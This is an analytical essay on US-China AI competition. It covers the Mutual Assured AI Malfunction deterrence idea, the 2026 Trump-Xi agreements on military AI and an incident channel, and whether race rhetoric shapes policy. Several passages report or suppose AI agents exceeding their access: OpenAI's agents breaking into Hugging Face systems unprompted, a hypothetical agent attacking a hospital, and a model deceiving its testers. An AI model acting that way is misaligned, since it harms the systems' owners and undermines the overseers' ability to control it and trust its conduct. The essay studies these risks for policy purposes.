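In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Chinese officials know that divisions inside the Trump administration are driving the latest curbs. She advises them to negotiate with the "friendly pockets" of Trump's team, which would mean treating the administration as several factions rather than one bloc. But China's Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures, and renewed limits on rare earths would mainly hurt American manufacturers who had no part in writing the curbs.

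### Deterrence by sabotage

Another strategy accepts that neither country will stop voluntarily and relies on fear. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a standoff they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

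1. A state that sees a rival close to superintelligence has to fear that the rival will dominate it, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
2. That state can find out about the project and disable it. Spies could quietly corrupt a training run, hackers could attack a data centre's power or cooling, and in the last resort missiles could destroy the building.
3. The rival knows this and holds back.
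4. Neither state makes a bid for dominance.

Step 3 works only if each country acts as a single bloc. In nuclear deterrence, the government that receives the threat also commands the missiles. But if Beijing threatened to sabotage an American training run, Sam Altman might be the person who would have to call off the run. The president could pass on the warning, but none of the tools his officials used in 2026 clearly lets them stop a training run.

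A threat might work on the company directly, since the owner of a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars has good reason to fear for it. But competition at home weakens the effect. If Anthropic were one month ahead of OpenAI, as in the example, disabling Anthropic for three months would set the United States back by one month. Anthropic would suffer badly, but OpenAI would gain from the attack and have less reason to fear one until it took the lead. To stop American progress, Beijing would have to disable all the leading developers at about the same time. That would be hard to keep secret, and Washington would be more likely to treat it as an act of war.

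States sometimes hold a government responsible for people it does not command. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States demanded that the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden, and invaded Afghanistan when they refused. International law offers some support for this. A state is not normally responsible for what private people do unless it directs or controls them, but the International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Chinese officials could tell Washington that they will blame it for whatever comes out of an American data centre, whoever owns it.

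This is probably the best reply on behalf of deterrence. A president who believed the threat would have a strong reason to seek authority over developers, and Congress would have a reason to grant it. But the reply works only if he gets that authority before the dangerous training run begins. The Taliban case is also weak support for deterrence, because the threat failed and led to a 20-year war.

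Other objections would apply even if each country were perfectly unified. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that sabotage is a much less certain threat than nuclear retaliation. A missile launch is also unmistakable, whereas progress towards superintelligence is gradual and has no obvious point at which a rival should attack. Jason Ross Arnold doubted in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could see each other's progress well enough. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). In their favour, deterrence has often worked without a precise line, and governments could make the limits clearer by discussing them.

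Having many developers makes a country's AI progress easier to observe in some ways and harder in others. Private companies employ foreigners, brief investors and talk to journalists, so a spy has more ways in than at a military laboratory. But there are several companies to watch, and a government may know little about what its own companies are doing. The American intelligence services might learn that a Chinese developer was close to a breakthrough before Beijing did. If Washington then wanted to threaten Beijing, it would first have to tell officials there about the company's work.

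Chinese developers may also use data centres outside China. The data centre in Johor might belong to a Malaysian company, contain American chips and have a Chinese developer as its main tenant. To stop that developer by force, American officials would have to attack Malaysia, so refusing a licence under the November rule would be much safer.

Sabotage is also hard to tell from an accident. Large training runs fail for ordinary reasons, as DeepSeek's reportedly did on Huawei's chips. A company that suspected sabotage might have trouble proving it, and a government might retaliate for a software bug. AI agents can also break into systems without being told to, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026. In an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche thought it unclear how, if agents got into sensitive American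 or Chinese infrastructure, either government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A state that expects sabotage would be especially hard to reassure.

### What two presidents can promise

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Those who hope for an agreement on AI argue that both governments would prefer some restraint to an unlimited race, that their leaders can settle the terms, and that each government can make its own side comply and check on the other. Of these, only the promise to make one's own side comply requires unity, and the three summits involved that promise to different degrees.

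In Beijing in May, the two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). But Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) described an earlier memo by Michael Kratsios, who advises Trump on science. He blamed "Chinese entities" for stealing the most advanced American AI in campaigns on an industrial scale. The word "entities" is diplomatically useful because it leaves open whether the Chinese government was behind the campaigns.

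The September summit in Washington produced the first new official arrangements. The two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS saw no major breakthrough, but analysts it cited thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments also agreed on a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and says both leaders agreed to that term, while the Chinese foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

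Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said on television the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. Xi's reported words were more general. According to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), he said that the two countries should coordinate so that AI always stays under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that they also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations as a whole.

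The military promise fits a bloc model well because armed forces take orders from their governments, and neither president needs OpenAI's or DeepSeek's consent to keep a human in the chain of command. The promise is weak because it lacks detail. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. An officer who approves one of a machine's targets every few seconds might satisfy the wording.

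The incident channel is different, because most incidents will begin at companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need technical staff and an agreed threshold for notifying each other. He suggested one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

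If an American company's agent broke into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu, the channel would help only if the company noticed, recognised the agent as its own and told the American government. Officials there would then have to decide that the incident met the threshold and call Beijing, where somebody would have to warn the hospital. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that even recognising the agent can take more than a week. According to OpenAI's report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been the hospital in Chengdu, the White House could have truthfully told Beijing on the first day that it knew nothing about the attack.

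American reporting duties are poorly suited to this purpose. California's SB 53 gives the largest developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, but the reports go to the state's emergency services office, not to Washington, and the Trump administration has been trying to curb state AI laws. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. That rule would probably cover an attack on a hospital, but it might not cover a model that deceived its testers inside a laboratory, which is the sort of incident the other government would most want early warning of.

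Even a strict reporting law depends on companies that have reasons to stay silent. Reporting an incident can frighten customers, invite lawsuits and lead to government inspections. If DeepSeek and Moonshot passed users' conversations to Claude, as they are accused of doing, neither company seems to have told the Chinese regulator. A government that fails to report an incident because it was never told has committed what Putnam calls involuntary defection, and the other side may well think it is hiding the incident.

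If the two states cannot speak for their companies, it would make sense to let the companies contact each other directly. Security teams at competing technology firms already warn each other about weaknesses in their products, often before they tell any government. OpenAI could call Alibaba within minutes of finding its agents on Alibaba's servers, if the two companies knew whom to call and neither government punished them for it. Such contacts could not replace an official channel if agents reached something like a nuclear command system. In that case, Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA, word should quickly reach both leaders.

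An agreement on pacing would require much more of each government than an incident channel would. Chris McGuire, the former export-control official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. His explanation relies on rivalry between the two states, but even if that rivalry eased, Trump would still have to get several competing companies to slow down together, and Xi would have to find out whether Chinese companies had slowed down.

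The governments might find it easier to agree on keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make this the second part of their strategy and compare it to the superpowers' shared interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The Straits Times lists AI-assisted bioweapons among the risks that concern both countries. On this issue, the governments' interests are closer to each other than to those of some of their own companies. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu attract users by publishing their models, which terrorists can also download. The best of these models are only months behind closed ones at cyberattacks, so anyone can soon download capabilities that only paying customers had before.

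To keep such a promise, Beijing would have to stop its developers from publishing their strongest models. It probably has the power to do this, but its draft export rules of October 2026 would let companies keep publishing once they registered. Washington would have to prevent the theft of closed American models, which depends on the security of each company that holds one. It would also have to decide what to do about American developers that publish their models.

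## Whether speaking of two blocs helps to create them

If the officials who plan for an AI race read often enough that a unified rival is racing, they may decide to race too and take closer control of their own companies. Some critics of the bloc model fear that it could come true this way, even if it was wrong at first.

### How the story could come true

These critics describe a process that begins when American officials hear that China, acting as one player, is racing to build AGI. The officials spend more on AI, restrict chip sales and ask American developers for help. Chinese officials respond with subsidies and export rules of their own, which the Americans take as proof that they were right about China. After several rounds, each government has more power over its developers and the developers have fewer ties abroad, so the bloc model has become more accurate.

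Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned early on, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that talk of a race, like an actual race, could tempt people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. But they also wrote that the talk reflected "real shifts in strategy", since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

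Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had become more critical by 2025, when he wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance had been constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a longer passage, apparently from the same paper, which says the real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not seem to be racing, but think it may feel compelled to if the story becomes widely accepted.

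Oliver Sourbut raised a similar worry about the word "China". He thought us-and-them language stops people from thinking clearly and makes them overlook outcomes that would benefit both sides.

Arguing that China isn't racing to AGI makes it harder to argue that talk of a race will cause one. Americans have talked about a Chinese race since 2017, so if China still isn't racing, the talk has had little effect. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, commits the country only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", Transformer reports, and Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power. Critics of the race framing can reply that few officials anywhere took AGI seriously before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so Beijing has had less time to respond than a 2017 start date implies.

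The process also works only if governments' choices depend on what they believe about each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies four assumptions behind the usual case for racing. One is that somebody else is racing or soon will be, since otherwise there is no urgency. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, the firms' beliefs about each other decide the outcome only when the danger is moderate.

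### What the companies said

American technology companies found the story of a race with China useful early on. According to Transformer, which cites the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

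In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square to try to win over the Chinese government. In April 2018 he testified before the Senate about how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. A press photographer captured his notes, which included a reply in case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies" (AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023)).

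Alexandr Wang's company, Scale AI, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The following year he told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Just after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War".

Companies and their allies used the same argument against particular laws. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls it a key argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. The table adds two later cases that Transformer describes or that show the argument failing.

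| Proposal | How people used China in the debate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust bills, 2021–22 | An industry group and 12 former security officials said the bills would help foreign rivals | The main bills never reached a full vote |
| Federal privacy bill, 2022 | The US Chamber of Commerce said it could hurt American companies in a race with China | It never reached a full vote |
| California's SB 1047, 2024, on safety testing | A website backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would "let China take the lead on AI" | The governor vetoed it |
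| Federal limits on state AI laws, 2025 | Supporters said that a patchwork of state laws would help China | The Senate rejected them 99–1 |

A Politico investigation cited by the AI Now Institute found that all 12 of the former officials had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. This is good evidence that companies promoted the story for their own ends, though, as Transformer accepts, some of the people who told it may have believed it.

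### Whether it changed policy

The table is weaker evidence that the story worked. Technology companies opposed three proposals that failed, but most bills fail. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, also opposed the privacy bill, objecting that it would override stronger protections in California. Governor Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He signed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later.

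Some officials rejected the argument. In his July 2021 order on competition, President Biden declared that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization". Events in China had also weakened the companies' case. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior Facebook executive, had said that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies. By the time Biden signed his order, Chinese regulators had fined Alibaba billions of yuan and forced Ant Group to restructure.

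*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race limits what legislators try to regulate. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that America would beat China by outracing it in innovation and not with "European-style regulations". But Cruz opposes much regulation that has nothing to do with China, so he would probably have opposed AI regulation anyway. A legislator who favoured an AI law and then stopped supporting it because of arguments about racing China would be stronger evidence.

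The chip controls are the strongest evidence that talk of two blocs influences policy. In 2021 a commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. The Biden administration imposed broad controls in October 2022, and Jason Matheny, a former member of the commission, was one of several people who did the key work on them. Spending also rose, but by less than the commission recommended. The Pentagon asked for about $800 million for AI in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024.

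Yet these officials do not seem to have been serving the industry. Matheny had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Nvidia called the controls "misguided", and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed strengthening them. If the story shaped the controls, its influence probably came more from people who believed it than from companies that profited from it.

Officials' belief in a race is also not enough to predict their policy. Biden's officials used the idea of a race to justify withholding chips from China, while David Sacks used it to justify selling them, because for him winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack".

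Much of this research also comes from a small group of people. The writer of Transformer's article draws on a paper he or she co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Rendall and colleagues rely partly on the same paper, so their agreement adds little evidence. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter regulation of large technology companies, collects real statements, but its timeline includes politicians and generals with no obvious stake in the industry as well as company executives.

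### China's 2017 plan and who moved first

Defenders of the race story can point out that Beijing announced its ambitions before most of these Americans spoke. In July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which set targets for China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). The plan covers factories, hospitals and schools, but also calls for closer links between civilian and military research.

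Four months later Schmidt told a security conference that the Chinese would catch up by 2020, overtake the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030 (quoted in AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*). He was presenting Beijing's three target dates as a forecast. That forecast has so far been too pessimistic for the United States, but he was responding to a real Chinese document.

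The Chinese plan was also partly a response. In it, the State Council noted that the major developed countries already treated AI as a way to strengthen their economies and protect their security. The Obama White House had published a research strategy for AI in October 2016. Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018) described the United States as the leader in military AI at the time, citing its use of algorithms against the Islamic State.

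| Years | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | The Pentagon plans to rely more on AI and autonomous weapons; Commerce blocks chips for Chinese supercomputers | The government sets up a national chip fund |
| 2016–17 | The White House publishes its research strategy; Schmidt gives his warning | The State Council publishes its AI plan |
| 2018–19 | Zuckerberg testifies; Commerce restricts sales to Huawei; Trump launches the American AI Initiative | The government sets up a second, larger chip fund |
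| 2021–22 | Schmidt's commission reports; Biden imposes broad chip controls | Regulators punish large technology companies |
| 2025 | Wang buys his advertisement; Trump publishes "Winning the Race" | Officials tell companies to avoid Nvidia chips; the State Council publishes "AI+" |

The first row counts against tracing the rivalry to Silicon Valley's lobbying. The Commerce Department blocked those chips in 2015 because it believed the supercomputers were helping China develop nuclear weapons, and a race to AGI was not yet a concern in Washington. China had set up its national chip fund the year before. Its armed forces had their own reasons to want AI, including the chance to exploit weaknesses in American military equipment, according to The Conversation's *China and the US are racing to develop AI weapons*.

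A spiral could still have made things worse. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls lead China to seek ways to pressure the United States. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the Biden-era controls were at least as likely to encourage Chinese innovation as to contain it. In both accounts, though, Beijing reacts to the loss of chips, so American speeches matter only to the extent that they helped bring about the controls.

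When Trump agreed in December 2025 to sell H200 chips to China, Beijing restricted purchases of them. This suggests that Chinese planners had their own reasons for wanting self-sufficiency, beyond the export controls, although they may also have learned from earlier controls that an American president can cut off supplies again.

### The costs of keeping quiet

Refusing to name a rivalry can also be dangerous. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that the United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would have one first. Germany had started a nuclear programme in 1939 but never came close to a weapon. The scientists who raised the alarm could not have known this, and they were right to warn people. If they had kept quiet and Germany had succeeded, Hitler might have had the only bomb. But the project they helped to start continued after the German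 threat had ended, and the Soviet Union copied its design, so their warning also contributed to a nuclear arms race.

People who believe an AI race is already under way can make the same case for speaking openly about it. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a congressional hearing that "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher" (Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*). If he is right, a government that avoids the word "race" may leave its developers poorly protected against spies. Two governments would also struggle to negotiate limits on a race that neither acknowledges.

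Critics reply that race talk makes negotiation harder. Kulacki writes that cooperation with China has become "anathema" to many people in American industry and government. In July 2025, days after Trump published his AI plan, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai told the researcher Samm Sacks that the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. But this is one unnamed person's account, and the Chinese government proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation the same week. Trump and Xi later agreed to an AI dialogue even though the American plan still had "Winning the Race" in its title.

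People can avoid much of this dilemma by naming the organisations involved. For example, a writer who says "Chinese officials made Meta give up Manus" can warn readers about a real use of state power without implying that DeepSeek was involved.

### What would settle the question

In one week of January 2025, Wang's advertisement appeared, OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion data-centre project, and the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry. A programme of that size takes more than a few days to plan, so the bank must have begun planning it before the American announcements, even though the timing makes it look like a response to them.

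Internal records would be much better evidence. The critics' case would be stronger if Chinese planning papers cited American speeches as a reason for a new programme, or if a memo showed an American official changing a decision after a company's briefing. It would be weaker if the same decisions appeared in drafts written before anyone mentioned a race. Few such records are likely to become public soon.

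Researchers could also compare AI with industries where the two countries compete but nobody expects a decisive winner. In 2024 the United States put a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars, and in 2025 China restricted exports of battery technology. Neither government had to believe anything about superintelligence to take these steps. If the two countries treat AI much as they treat cars, the language of an AGI race probably explains little of their behaviour.

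Even if talk of two blocs does have an effect, it might not turn both countries into blocs. Washington's controls and Beijing's responses have weakened ties between the two countries, as the critics would expect. But American companies have mostly used the idea of a race to argue that their government should leave them alone, and every law they defeat leaves Washington with less power to direct them than it would have had. Beijing has responded to the rivalry with travel approvals and draft export rules, which increase its control over Chinese developers. If this continues, talk of two blocs may do more to unify China than the United States.
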